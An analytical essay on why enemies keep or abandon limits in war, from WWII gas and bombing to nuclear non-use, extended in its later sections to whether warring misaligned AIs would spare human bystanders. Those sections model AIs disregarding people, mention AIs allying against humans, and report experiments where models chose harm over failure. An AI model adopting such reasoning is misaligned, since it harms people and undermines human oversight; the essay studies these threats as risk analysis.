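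In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, the philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) chose the trench truces because they considered them the most famous detailed application of the model to a real case, and arguably the best. They conclude that the model's success there is greatly overstated. In *How Models Fail*, Arnold (2015) finds practically no successful empirical applications of the simulations that followed Axelrod's. The condition that δ must be at least 0.5 is mathematically correct for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but those numbers are illustrative, and the trench truces aren't evidence that any real enemies faced similar payoffs.

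### Which laws of war governments kept

Morrow and Jo (2006) provide broader evidence in a dataset on conduct in twentieth-century interstate wars, from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, they judged how well each side had kept the rules towards the other on nine subjects, such as prisoners of war and chemical and biological weapons. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of the later book, reports the results. In 947 cases with evidence on conduct during the fighting, states complied fully in 41%, to a high degree in 32% and to a low degree in 21%. In the remaining 6%, the state committed major violations on a massive scale.

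Enemies tended to behave alike. The two sides were at the same one of these four levels in 54% of comparisons, and no more than one level apart in 93%. Morrow still finds a connection between the two sides' conduct after allowing for other factors, including the intensity of the war, which might push both sides towards atrocities without either responding to the other. The connection is loose, and he says it is not tit for tat. Each score covers a whole war, so the scores can't show which side was responding to the other.

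Morrow's estimates, based on the dates of first violations, give a state about a 15% chance of breaking a given rule in the first month of a war. Once its enemy had broken the rule, the state had about a five in six chance of breaking it too within five days, and a 95% chance within a month. This timing fits retaliation well, though it doesn't prove that the second violation was meant that way.

Treaties matter in this account mainly because each side learns from them what to expect. A government that ratifies or formally accepts a treaty signals that it will keep the rules if its enemy does. In *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow contrasts two American medics. One walked into the open to reach a wounded man because he expected the Germans to respect his Red Cross bib. The other, in the Pacific, carried a carbine and refused to wear the symbol because it would have made him a target.

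In the raw figures, states complied fully only slightly more often when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty (42% of cases) than when they had not (39%). But some subjects are harder to regulate than others, and no treaty on aerial bombing had ever come into force. After allowing for such differences, Morrow finds that states responded between 28% and 162% more strongly to each other's violations when both had ratified, and that full compliance was somewhat more likely. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) reports that ratification made democracies more likely to comply but did not affect other states' behaviour. Compliance was worst when only one side had ratified.

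The German army treated prisoners from different countries very differently in the Second World War. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's book, reports that about 4% of prisoners from the Western powers died in German camps, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. This fits Morrow's theory, because Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the relevant treaties and the Soviet Union had not. Nazi racial ideology is an obvious alternative explanation, and this comparison can't separate the two.

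What a rule covered affected compliance at least as much as reciprocity did. The table gives Morrow's average scores for both sides combined, where 2 means both complied fully and 8 is the worst possible score. The last column shows who was typically in a position to break the rule.

| Subject | Average score | Who could break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2.49 | Only troops whose commanders had issued the weapons |
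| Ceasefires | 3.29 | Local commanders |
| Aerial bombing | 3.39 | Pilots |
| Conduct at sea | 3.56 | Ship captains |
| Cultural property | 4.18 | Any soldier |
| Treatment of the wounded | 4.24 | Any soldier |
| Prisoners of war | 4.64 | Any soldier |
| Treatment of civilians | 5.09 | Any soldier |

Morrow explains this order by treating violations by individuals as noise. When any soldier can kill a prisoner, the enemy can't easily tell whether a killing was one soldier's crime or the army's policy, and both sides may fall into the kind of feud that a mistake sets off under tit for tat. Gas attacks, by contrast, need a decision by higher command. AIs might keep limits better than armies do, because an AI in firm control of its weapons would have no undisciplined soldiers. But if it killed people by accident, a rival would still have to guess whether it had meant to.

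Rules that protect civilians have another problem besides noise. Morrow adds that civilians, unlike enemy soldiers, often can't retaliate against an army that harms them, which removes an immediate deterrent.

Retaliation also fails when a rule favours one side. At the start of the First World War, France seized German merchant ships, and Germany could do little in return because the British had confined its fleet to harbour. Within a month, Germany had lost almost two-thirds of its merchant shipping to seizures and to internment in neutral ports. The legal scholar Eric Posner argues in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, because it gains from doing so even if the enemy breaks the rule as well. In the repeated game, such a state gets more when neither side holds back than when both do, so no threat to reply in kind can deter it,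 however much it cares about the future.

States generally replied to violations in kind. Morrow tested whether a violation on one subject also led the enemy to behave worse on another, such as by attacking civilians in return for the abuse of prisoners. Of 28 possible links, only five passed a lenient statistical test, about two more than chance would produce, and in two of those five, violations on one subject went with better conduct on the other. Enemies therefore rarely retaliated for a violation of one rule by breaking another, and one limit could collapse while others held.

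### Who does the punishing

A state that retaliates in kind is usually responding to an injury to its own people or property. Morrow's data cover only how enemies treated one another, which is why he left out the law on neutral countries, so they can't show what happens when the injury is to someone else. Chilton sees a wider problem with the theory: if governments keep treaties mainly because they fear retaliation from the other parties, it is hard to explain human rights treaties, since a government that abuses its own citizens does not directly harm those parties.

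In principle, the party that punishes a breach need not be the one it hurt, as Binmore notes of games with more than two players. There is some support for this in real wars. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study of attacks on civilians, argues that warring states may spare civilians if they expect outside states to intervene. But this works only if some outsider is willing and able to act. In the trenches, and in the wars that Morrow studied, the party hurt by a breach was the one that punished it.

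## Cases in which enemies held back, and how restraint ended

Britain and Germany fought each other from September 1939 to May 1945, and neither used poison gas on the other's soldiers or cities. Both refrained from bombing each other's cities for about a year, then abandoned that restraint. A rule against sinking merchant ships without warning began to fail on the first day of the war. The enemies were the same in all three cases, so fear of retaliation can explain the different results only if it was stronger for some weapons than for others.

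Scholars have proposed three other explanations for restraint. A weapon may go unused because it is not very useful. People may feel a taboo, a revulsion so strong that they rule the weapon out without weighing its advantages. Or armed forces may prefer the kind of war they have trained for and neglect other kinds. We can compare these explanations across the three wartime limits and a fourth case, the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945.

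### Poison gas in Europe

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that the ban owed a lot to luck. A conference at The Hague in 1899 outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban didn't matter much. Germany released chlorine in the First World War anyway. After the war, the chemical industry and the gas-warfare lobby exaggerated the danger of gas, hoping to win tariffs and save their departments from closure. Their exaggerations frightened people into wanting a ban.

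At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through an absolute ban on first use. The other delegates agreed because it seemed only to repeat earlier bans. The resulting treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

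All the main European powers could have broken the ban. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, and Britain planned to use gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed. Price and Tannenwald report that most historians give three reasons why nobody did. Each side warned that it would reply in kind, governments and publics abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald attribute this unreadiness partly to the legal and moral objections that had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon in peacetime.

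The limit on using gas survived at least one serious accident. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying mustard gas, which the Allies wanted at hand in case Germany used gas first. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side treated the disaster as the start of a gas war. The limit held on Europe's battlefields until Germany surrendered.

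The restraint on using gas in the Second World War did not protect people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, and Japan used it against Chinese forces. Germany did not use gas in battle against the Allies, but it murdered Jews in gas chambers on an enormous scale.

### City bombing in 1939 and 1940

No treaty on bombing was in force in 1939. On 1 September, President Roosevelt asked the European governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, arguing that the city was defended. But it did not bomb London or Paris, and British bombers over Germany mostly dropped leaflets. George Quester's *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe* (1963) points out that people remember the non-use of gas as the great exception in a nearly total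 war but overlook the limits on bombing, which lasted unexpectedly long.

Both sides had reasons to wait. Britain's bomber force was small, and its government expected to come off worse in an exchange of bombing. Germany needed its aircraft to support the army. Hitler also hoped Britain would make peace, and he reserved the decision to bomb London for himself.

The limit wore away during 1940. On 14 May, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while the city was negotiating its surrender. The next day the British cabinet allowed attacks on oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. British crews could barely find a town at night, so they also hit houses. That summer the German air force attacked British ports, airfields and aircraft factories. On the night of 24 August some of its crews, apparently lost, dropped their bombs on central London.

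Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night. They did little damage, but more raids followed, and on 4 September Hitler promised in a speech to wipe out British cities. Three days later the German air force attacked London with a large force. German bombing had killed more than 40,000 people in Britain by the following May, and bombing by all sides killed around 600,000 European civilians during the war.

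This resembles the feud that a single mistake sets off under tit for tat, except that the retaliation escalated. But a mistake did not have to end restraint. On 10 May 1940, German aircraft accidentally bombed Freiburg, in Germany, killing 57 people. Germany publicly blamed the Allies but did not bomb a British or French city in return. By late August, both governments were readier to retaliate. Germany's switch to bombing London helped Britain by taking pressure off its airfields, although it is disputed whether Churchill foresaw this.

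### Submarines and merchant ships

A protocol signed in London in 1936, which Germany accepted, barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until they had put its passengers and crew in a place of safety. Lifeboats on the open sea usually did not count. The rule did not protect ships that refused to stop or resisted a search.

A submarine that followed this rule gave up most of what made it dangerous. It had to surface, where one gun on a merchant ship could sink it, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to save.

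On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine commander mistook the liner *Athenia* for an armed ship and sank it without warning, killing more than 110 people. Hitler was anxious not to provoke the United States and ordered submarines to leave passenger ships alone. Germany also denied responsibility. The British concluded that Germany had abandoned the rule. They armed merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and ram them if they could.

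Each of these measures gave the German navy a reason to ask for looser orders. It won permission to attack armed ships without warning, then ships sailing without lights, then nearly all ships in certain waters. In August 1940 Germany announced that it would sink any ship on sight in a wide zone around Britain. None of these steps broke a limit as clearly as firing the first gas shell would have.

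Britain began sinking ships on sight off Scandinavia in the spring of 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the London rules. They did not base his sentence on those breaches because the British and American navies had also sunk ships on sight.

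Germany held back at first because it feared provoking the United States, which was neutral and had entered the previous war partly because Americans had drowned in German attacks. Fear of British submarines mattered less, because Germany depended far less on merchant shipping than Britain did.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No norm against using nuclear weapons existed when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Price and Tannenwald stress that those attacks seemed little different from earlier bombing, since American bombers had already burned most of Japan's large cities and the firestorms in Tokyo had caused more destruction than the bomb on Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to drop as many bombs as were ready. The army's chief of staff briefly looked into using atomic bombs on the battlefield if American troops invaded Japan.

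For about ten years the United States could have used nuclear weapons again with little fear of nuclear retaliation. It faced crises over Berlin, Korea, French Indochina and the islands off Taiwan, and thought its conventional forces were weak. President Truman, who had ordered the first attacks, was horrified at the thought of ordering another. President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any others. When they discussed how to end the Korean War in 1953, hostile public opinion seems to have worried them more than any material obstacle. In 1958, officials who thought Dulles was too eager to use such weapons over Quemoy and Matsu estimated how many civilians would die, and there is some evidence that the estimates made him less eager.

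Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. By the Gulf War of 1991, American officials had effectively ruled out using one against Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. One official reportedly explained, "We just don't do things like that."

The same war exposed a weakness in taboos on particular weapons. The coalition destroyed Iraq's electricity and water systems, and vast numbers of civilians died from infectious disease and lack of food, clean water and medical care. Price and Tannenwald suggest the nuclear taboo may have "permissive effects", because it lets governments do comparable harm by means that carry no stigma.

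### Retaliation and usefulness

None of the four explanations fits every case.

| Explanation | Gas in Europe | City bombing | Submarines | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Fits | Fits the early restraint, but retaliation then drove the escalation | Weak, because Germany had less shipping to lose | Fits once the Soviet Union could reply, but not before |
| Low usefulness | Fits in part | Fits poorly, as many expected bombing to be decisive | Fits the collapse, as the rule took away most of the weapon's value | Fits poorly, as planners saw many uses |
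| Moral taboo | Fits | Many people were appalled, but the limit failed | Many people were appalled, but the limit failed | Fits, increasingly over time |
| Habits of armed forces | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fails, as the American military planned to use them |

Price and Tannenwald challenge the first explanation, fear of retaliation, with cases in which the enemy couldn't retaliate in kind. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, although it would have been extremely effective there and Japan posed no threat of gas in return. A defender of the retaliation theory might answer that using gas in the Pacific could have ended the ban in Europe too, where British cities were exposed, and that an American nuclear attack in 1950 might have led the Soviet army to march into Western Europe. But these replies count any unwelcome consequence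 as retaliation, which makes the theory hard to test.

Price and Tannenwald also ask why fear of retaliation should have restrained the use of gas more than fire-bombing, which was just as terrible. They answer that decades of treaties and speeches had set gas apart. But morality doesn't have to explain all of the difference. A gas attack is an obvious breach that only commanders can order, whereas people being bombed can't tell whether a bomb was meant for a railway yard or for the houses next to it.

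Two AIs could set a weapon apart in this sense without feeling anything about it. Retaliation is therefore the most likely of the four explanations to hold between AIs, as long as each can detect a breach, survive it and hurt the other in return. That last condition might be hard to meet if the reply has to use the same weapon. The threat of gas deterred European governments because their own people could be gassed in return, but an AI that released a pathogen couldn't be infected by one released in reply.

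Low usefulness could also restrain AIs, since any competent planner avoids wasting effort. But it is easy to explain past restraint this way with hindsight, by assuming that a weapon nobody used wasn't worth using. Price and Tannenwald object that gas would have been enormously useful at Dunkirk, on D-Day and in the Pacific. People also overestimate how useful a weapon will be. According to Harrison and Voth's *War of attrition* (2025), a study of economic warfare between Britain and Germany, the bombing war was poorly understood beforehand, and the modern industrial economy proved a tough target. Both sides gave up a limit that had protected their cities for a weapon that was less decisive than its advocates had promised.

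Restraint of this kind lasts only until the weapon improves or the situation changes. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why states have not used nuclear weapons, considers how low-yield precision weapons might affect the tradition of non-use. If a taboo prevents their use, greater accuracy should change little. But if states have held back because the bombs cost too much and kill too indiscriminately, cheaper and more accurate ones could make their use more likely.

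### The habits of armed forces

In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro examines submarine warfare, bombing and gas in the Second World War. He argues that militaries' organisational cultures, by which he means their settled beliefs about how to fight, shaped restraint more than the balance of power or international norms did.

The Royal Navy was built around battleships and gave little thought to using submarines against trade, so it had less interest in dropping the rule than the German navy, which saw submarines as a way to cut Britain's supply lines. In the air the positions were reversed. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had prepared mainly to support troops. Neither country's army was keen on gas, partly because it would have hindered the kind of war each expected to fight.

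This theory also helps explain why some accidents matter more than others. Legro argued in a 1994 article that a military will seize on accidents that suit the kind of war it wants to fight, according to Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II*, a set of archived student notes. The stray bombs on London gave the Royal Air Force a reason to do what it had long planned, but the gas at Bari gave nobody such a reason.

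Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the theory. They had been central to American military plans since the late 1940s, and Price and Tannenwald attribute the norm against using them to civilian leaders and the public rather than to the armed forces. If American decisions had followed military habits, the United States would probably have used the bomb again.

Training could give AIs habits like those that armed forces acquire from their regiments and staff colleges. A system that had practised mainly one kind of operation might rate it too highly and neglect others. It might also take over weapons and war plans that human armed forces had designed. This is speculation, and Legro's cases give no reason to expect such habits to favour restraint, since the same kind of institutional preference led armed forces both to keep gas in storage and to bomb Berlin.

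### Is there a taboo?

The best evidence for a taboo on gas comes from how governments have defended using it. In the First World War, Germany argued that gas was no crueller than shattering soldiers with artillery. When the United States Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed called gas the more humane weapon, since it might blind an enemy for an hour instead of riddling him with shrapnel. Iraq made no such argument after gassing Iranians in the 1980s. It did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, and even then it said it supported the general rule against it. After the gas attack in Syria in 2013, both sides denied responsibility, and Price (2013) argued that the outcry had reinforced the taboo.

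Many people in 1939 thought that bombing cities and drowning merchant crews were barbaric, but both became routine, so revulsion alone did not preserve those limits. The taboo on gas may be partly a result of restraint as well as a cause of it. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a history programme, Price says that we never got used to images of civilians choking on gas as we did to images of civilians killed by bombs. The longer gas went unused, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it. If so, a taboo can preserve an established limit, but something else has to sustain the limit until the taboo develops.

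Survey experiments have cast doubt on the nuclear taboo, which, if real, would stop people from choosing a nuclear strike even when it was more likely to work. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a terrorist group with a nuclear weapons laboratory that the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both were equally likely to work, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one 45%, about half preferred the nuclear strike.

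*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) raised the number of deaths. In the survey's scenario, as described in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017), Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can order a ground invasion that would probably kill 20,000 more, or an air strike on a major Iranian city. Depending on the version of the survey, the air strike was a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

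Every strike was more popular than the invasion except the one that would kill 2 million people. At least 59% of respondents said they would support the president's decision to carry out the strike they had read about, even if they would have chosen differently. Another version added the option of a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. In that version, 41.1% chose the deal, but 40.3% still preferred to drop the bomb. Preble attributes the preference for the bomb to a hunger for vengeance, since the war could have ended without it.

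A larger experiment suggests that people's support for a nuclear strike depends heavily on how many of their own soldiers they expect to lose. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, gave 2,957 Americans versions of the Iran scenario in which the United States would win the ground war anyway. When the story mentioned no American deaths, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When 40,000 troops were expected to die, 50% did. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. When expected American losses were below 8,000, support differed little between the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians and the one that would kill 2 million.

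Critics argue that these surveys partly create the attitudes they measure. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and added an open question about what the United States should do. Most people then rejected both the invasion and the strike on the city, and suggested negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, according to UMass Amherst. In an article carried by Iran Daily, the researchers write that support fell dramatically when they first prompted people to think about the ethics or legality of attacking civilians. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios leave out real political stakes. During the actual American war with Iran in 2026, 55% of Americans told pollsters that striking electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians would be morally unacceptable, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans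 View the Iran War*.

The replies show that many people will avoid massacring civilians if they can see another way out. They do not restore the idea of an absolute ban, because such a ban would have to hold even when people are forced to choose between two terrible options. The experiments do not show that leaders would behave as respondents say they would. Eisenhower and Dulles held back partly because they expected a public backlash, and that expectation could restrain them even if it was wrong.

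Outsiders might not disapprove of a nuclear strike either. Experiments in the United States and India, described in a Lawfare article, found that people were no less supportive of a hypothetical present-day strike when an allied or partner country carried it out than when their own government did. Between 37% and 54% approved of strikes by foreign countries. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. These findings contrast with a 1950 American policy document, quoted in Schwartz (2024), which predicted that more people abroad than at home would doubt the justice of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

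Warring AIs would have no voters to fear, and they would have no aversion to particular weapons unless training gave them one. Training might do so, because much of the human writing that models learn from describes nerve gas and nuclear weapons as abhorrent, and developers teach models to refuse to help build them. A misaligned AI could keep that aversion, since training that fails to give a system the right goals may still shape what it is willing to do. But if the aversion resembles what the surveys found in people, it will weaken as holding back becomes a greater disadvantage, and it may cover only the weapons that people have singled out. An aversion to killing humans by any means would protect people better, but that would be kindness towards humans rather than restraint in war.

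## Why bystanders are harder to protect than enemy civilians

Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities in 1939 partly because each had cities of its own to lose. This restraint required each side to care about its own civilians, but not about the enemy's. Misaligned AIs may have no people of their own, and humans caught in a war between them would be bystanders to both sides.

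The argument that this leaves people exposed has four steps:

1. Enemies keep a limit if each expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it.
2. That loss usually comes from a reply in kind.
3. Humans belong to neither AI, so a human death is not in itself a loss to either.
4. If A kills people and B replies by killing more people, A has therefore lost nothing.

This conclusion might not hold if B replies with something that does hurt A, such as an attack on its chip factories, or if A wants people alive for its own reasons.

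### Nothing to hit in return

Goldstein finds a version of this problem in a war between AIs and humans. Schelling pointed out that it matters whether one side can respond in kind when the other crosses a limit. American nuclear strategy relied on this kind of symmetry. In 1962 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara proposed aiming at an enemy's armed forces rather than its population, which would give the enemy "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities", but only if the enemy had cities of its own.

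Goldstein argues that any general-purpose AI system might take part in the fighting, so AIs may not divide into soldiers and civilians as people do. They may have no farms, homes or towns. Humans would then have no way to do to AIs what AIs could do to them, and tit for tat can't begin until both sides can tell what would count as the same move. Distance may also give less protection. Armies get weaker the further they travel, which keeps states on different continents fairly safe from each other, but software may not weaken in the same way.

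Goldstein's remedies try to create the missing symmetry. Developers could keep civilian AIs clearly separate from military ones, or give AIs partly biological bodies, so that weapons that harm people would threaten them too. Another remedy draws on physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that enemies publish "price lists" for acts of war. Humans could match each of their cities to a computing cluster, which they would destroy if AIs destroyed the city.

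A commenter on Goldstein's summary of the paper objected that the paper describes one united human party and one united AI party. If the AIs fight each other instead, much of the symmetry returns, but only between the AIs. Each has chips, power stations and data centres that the other can hit, so each can retaliate in kind if the other breaks a bargain to spare them, but that bargain doesn't cover nearby towns.

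Medieval knights had a similar arrangement for sparing each other. About 900 of them fought at Brémule in 1119 and only three died, which the chronicler Orderic Vitalis put down to their armour, their fear of God and their fellowship in arms. But medieval armies also went on long raids in which they burned villages and killed indiscriminately. A knight had a reason to spare another knight, because he might one day need the same mercy himself, but he had no such reason to spare a peasant. The peasants also fed and paid an enemy lord, so they were not quite bystanders, and raiders had a reason to attack them.

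### What it takes to keep a rule that protects bystanders

A small extension of the repeated game shows how much an AI would have to care about human survival. In each round, two warring AIs choose whether to spare people or disregard them. An AI that disregards people takes their farmland and water, or fires through their cities, without regard for who dies. Three quantities matter:

- the stake, s, is what human survival is worth to an AI per round, for whatever reason;
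- the cost of sparing, k, is what an AI gives up per round by working around people, even when its rival does the same;
- the advantage, a, is what an AI gains over its rival in a round by disregarding people while the rival spares them.

The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B spares people | B disregards people |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares people** | 3 + s, 3 + s | 3 − a, 3 + k + a |
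| **A disregards people** | 3 + k + a, 3 − a | 3 + k, 3 + k |

In Axelrod's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side got 3 when both kept the limit and 1 when both broke it, so each had reason to avoid a mutual breach. Here each side gets 3 + k when both break it, where k is the gain from disregarding people. If neither AI has a stake in people, both do better by disregarding them than by sparing them, so a threat to retaliate in kind deters neither side.

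Suppose each AI threatens that, after one breach by its rival, it will disregard people for good. It can then expect:

- from sparing people for good, (3 + s)/(1 − δ);
- from a breach now, 3 + k + a, followed by 3 + k in every later round, which equals 3 + k + a + δ(3 + k)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that sparing is at least as good when s − k ≥ (1 − δ)a, or

δ ≥ 1 − (s − k)/a.

Since δ must be below 1, the rule can survive only if s is greater than k, meaning that an AI values human survival more than what it would save by ignoring people. The AI must also be patient enough for the later losses from breaking the rule to outweigh the advantage of moving first. The next table sets that advantage at 2 and k at 0.2.

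| Stake (s) | Lowest δ at which sparing holds | Highest chance that any round is the last, for a perfectly patient AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The rule fails whatever the chance |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 2.2 or more | 0 | Any |

With a stake of 2.2, which is k + a, an AI does at least as well by sparing people as by disregarding them, even in a single round, provided its rival spares them too. But it still has to trust the rival, because if only one AI spares people, it gives up the advantage without saving them. With a stake of 2.5, it should spare people only if it thinks the rival is at least 88% likely to do so.

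Both AIs have to meet the condition. If A's stake is 1 and B's is 0, B will break the rule however patient it is. The model also assumes that a single breach destroys the whole stake at once. If a breach kills only some people, the AI that breaks the rule keeps part of its stake while it collects the advantage, and the required δ is higher than in the table.

### Could a bigger threat protect people?

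B could threaten something worse than disregarding people, such as total war, which gives each AI 1 per round. If A has no stake in people, it gets 3 per round by sparing them, or 5.2 once and 1 in every later round if it breaks the rule. Sparing them is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5.2 − 4.2δ, so δ must be at least 2.2/4.2, or about 0.52, which is only slightly more than the 0.5 required in Axelrod's version. In theory, then, two AIs that care nothing for people could keep a rule that protects people.

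The warring AI systems would have little reason to want a rule that protects bystanders. If they agree to drop it, each gets a payoff of 3.2 a round instead of 3, and they can save the threat of total war for protecting things they value.

The threat is also hard to believe. Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out that endless mutual punishment hurts the innocent side as well as the guilty one, so the threat of it may be implausible if the players can renegotiate after a breach. Suppose A floods an inhabited valley to cool its data centres. B can start a war that leaves each with 1 per round, or propose that both stop protecting people, which leaves each with 3.2.

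If each AI has a stake of 1, renegotiation helps protect people. Each AI gets 4 by returning to the rule and 3.2 by abandoning it, so both have a reason to forgive a breach and start again. Forgiveness makes the next breach more tempting, but both sides still want the rule. If they have no stake, any conversation between them is likely to end the rule.

Communication usually helps enemies limit a war, but it could make things worse for people who have no say in it. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between AI agents, warns that cooperation among agents that disregard everyone else's interests may harm society as a whole. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* goes further, challenging the hope that people could stay safe by playing several AIs of roughly equal capability off against each other. Warring AIs could drop a rule that protects humans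 without forming an alliance, if they all wanted to be rid of the burden of following it.

The bigger threat has little historical support either. Morrow found that states rarely answered the breach of one rule by breaking another, even when the victims were their own people. An AI that went to total war over the deaths of strangers would be doing what states seldom did for their own citizens.

A burdensome rule might still survive because the AIs are cautious. If they have settled on several limits, A may hesitate to break the one protecting people in case B concludes that none of them still apply. This is more plausible when k is small, because neither side would gain much by renegotiating. But caution only delays the problem, since either AI can propose dropping that rule while keeping the rest.

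### How little would an AI have to care?

If the threat of retaliation can't protect people by itself, their survival depends heavily on whether AIs would have a stake in it. The most common argument for optimism is that even a tiny stake would be enough. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would probably deprive AIs of well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth as well would probably take less than a billionth, and keeping people only as digital copies of their minds might take about a trillionth.

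Christiano estimates, in his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most human societies would spend far more than that on many goals, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

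The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a gift isn't likely just because the giver would barely miss it. The Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77.18, and he doesn't send that amount to everyone who asks. The comparison undercuts the claim that AIs would leave people alone simply because doing so would take few resources. It is weaker against the claim that they might care a little, because a man who won't give a stranger $77 may still be quite unwilling to kill the stranger for it.

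Estimates of whether AIs would care about people at all differ widely. Greenblatt puts the chance that they will have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, including outside motives such as payment from aliens who care about human survival. A commenter under his notes gives no more than 10% to 15%. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. All three are guessing how training will shape the goals of systems that don't exist yet.

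What exactly an AI cares about also matters. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that there are many ways to care slightly about humanity and that few of them lead to good outcomes. An AI might want to preserve people after editing them to suit its tastes, or decide that digitised brains are enough. Greenblatt makes the related point that an AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house them in a shelter. An AI at war that wants only the human species to continue could settle for a few thousand people in a bunker. It would then have no stake in anyone else's survival and no reason to spare their cities.

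### Why a tiny stake is worth less in a race

The argument from tiny care compares s with k, which is the right comparison in peacetime. If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI only has to value them a little more than that. In a war, s − k must also be at least (1 − δ)a, and a can be large even when k is tiny, as with Christiano's few days' head start.

Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that AIs will have a large motive to keep people alive, by which he means more than one part in a thousand. In the model, a normal round is worth 3 points, so a thousandth of that is roughly a stake of 0.003. With an advantage of 2, the rule holds only if δ is at least 0.9985, even if an AI loses nothing by sparing people when both do it. A perfectly patient AI would then break the rule if the chance that a round is the last exceeded about 1 in 670. If the advantage were only 0.01, a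 δ of 0.7 would be enough. The same small stake may therefore protect people when there is little to win by rushing, but give them almost no protection when the first to move could win the war.

Greenblatt accepts much of this. He thinks extremely small motives to spare humans are unlikely to prevent killings that help an AI win or keep power, and can also fail if an AI is impatient. An AI that urgently needs the month may lose far more than one part in a million by giving it up.

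Experiments on earlier models provide some evidence of this pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* found that models generally preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when they had any, but consistently chose harm over failure when they had none. The researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice between harm and failure, and the stakes were far lower than in a war. But a war between equals would often present an AI with the same kind of choice.

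### People as workers and allies

An AI that cares nothing for people may still find them useful. Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a version of its model in which a single such AI rules people who can't escape. If the AI seizes everything they have, they will produce much less in future. It can instead take a smaller share each year, as a tax.

Suppose that seizing everything brings the AI 10 this year and 1 every year after, while taxing brings 4 every year. Taxing is at least as good when the AI's discount factor δ is at least (10 − 4)/(10 − 1), or about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital mind to exceed that threshold easily because it has backups and no natural lifespan, so most of its existence is still ahead of it.

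War undermines that reasoning. A backup doesn't help an AI tax a province that its rival has conquered, so an AI that expects to lose the province has a reason to take everything at once. Thompson does consider a world in which many AIs each have only a weak claim to what people own. People there produce just enough to live on until an AI pays them in advance, and an AI that isn't patient enough to pay ignores them. The model leaves out the case of an AI that wants the land under their houses and so wouldn't ignore them.

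Thompson also argues that people would stay useful even to an AI that outperforms them at everything, because it would gain by spending its time on harder problems and leaving ordinary work to humans. Soares thinks this would last only until the AI could build something better out of the same materials. He points to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. People need food, water and space, and an AI may be able to run more productive machines on the same land.

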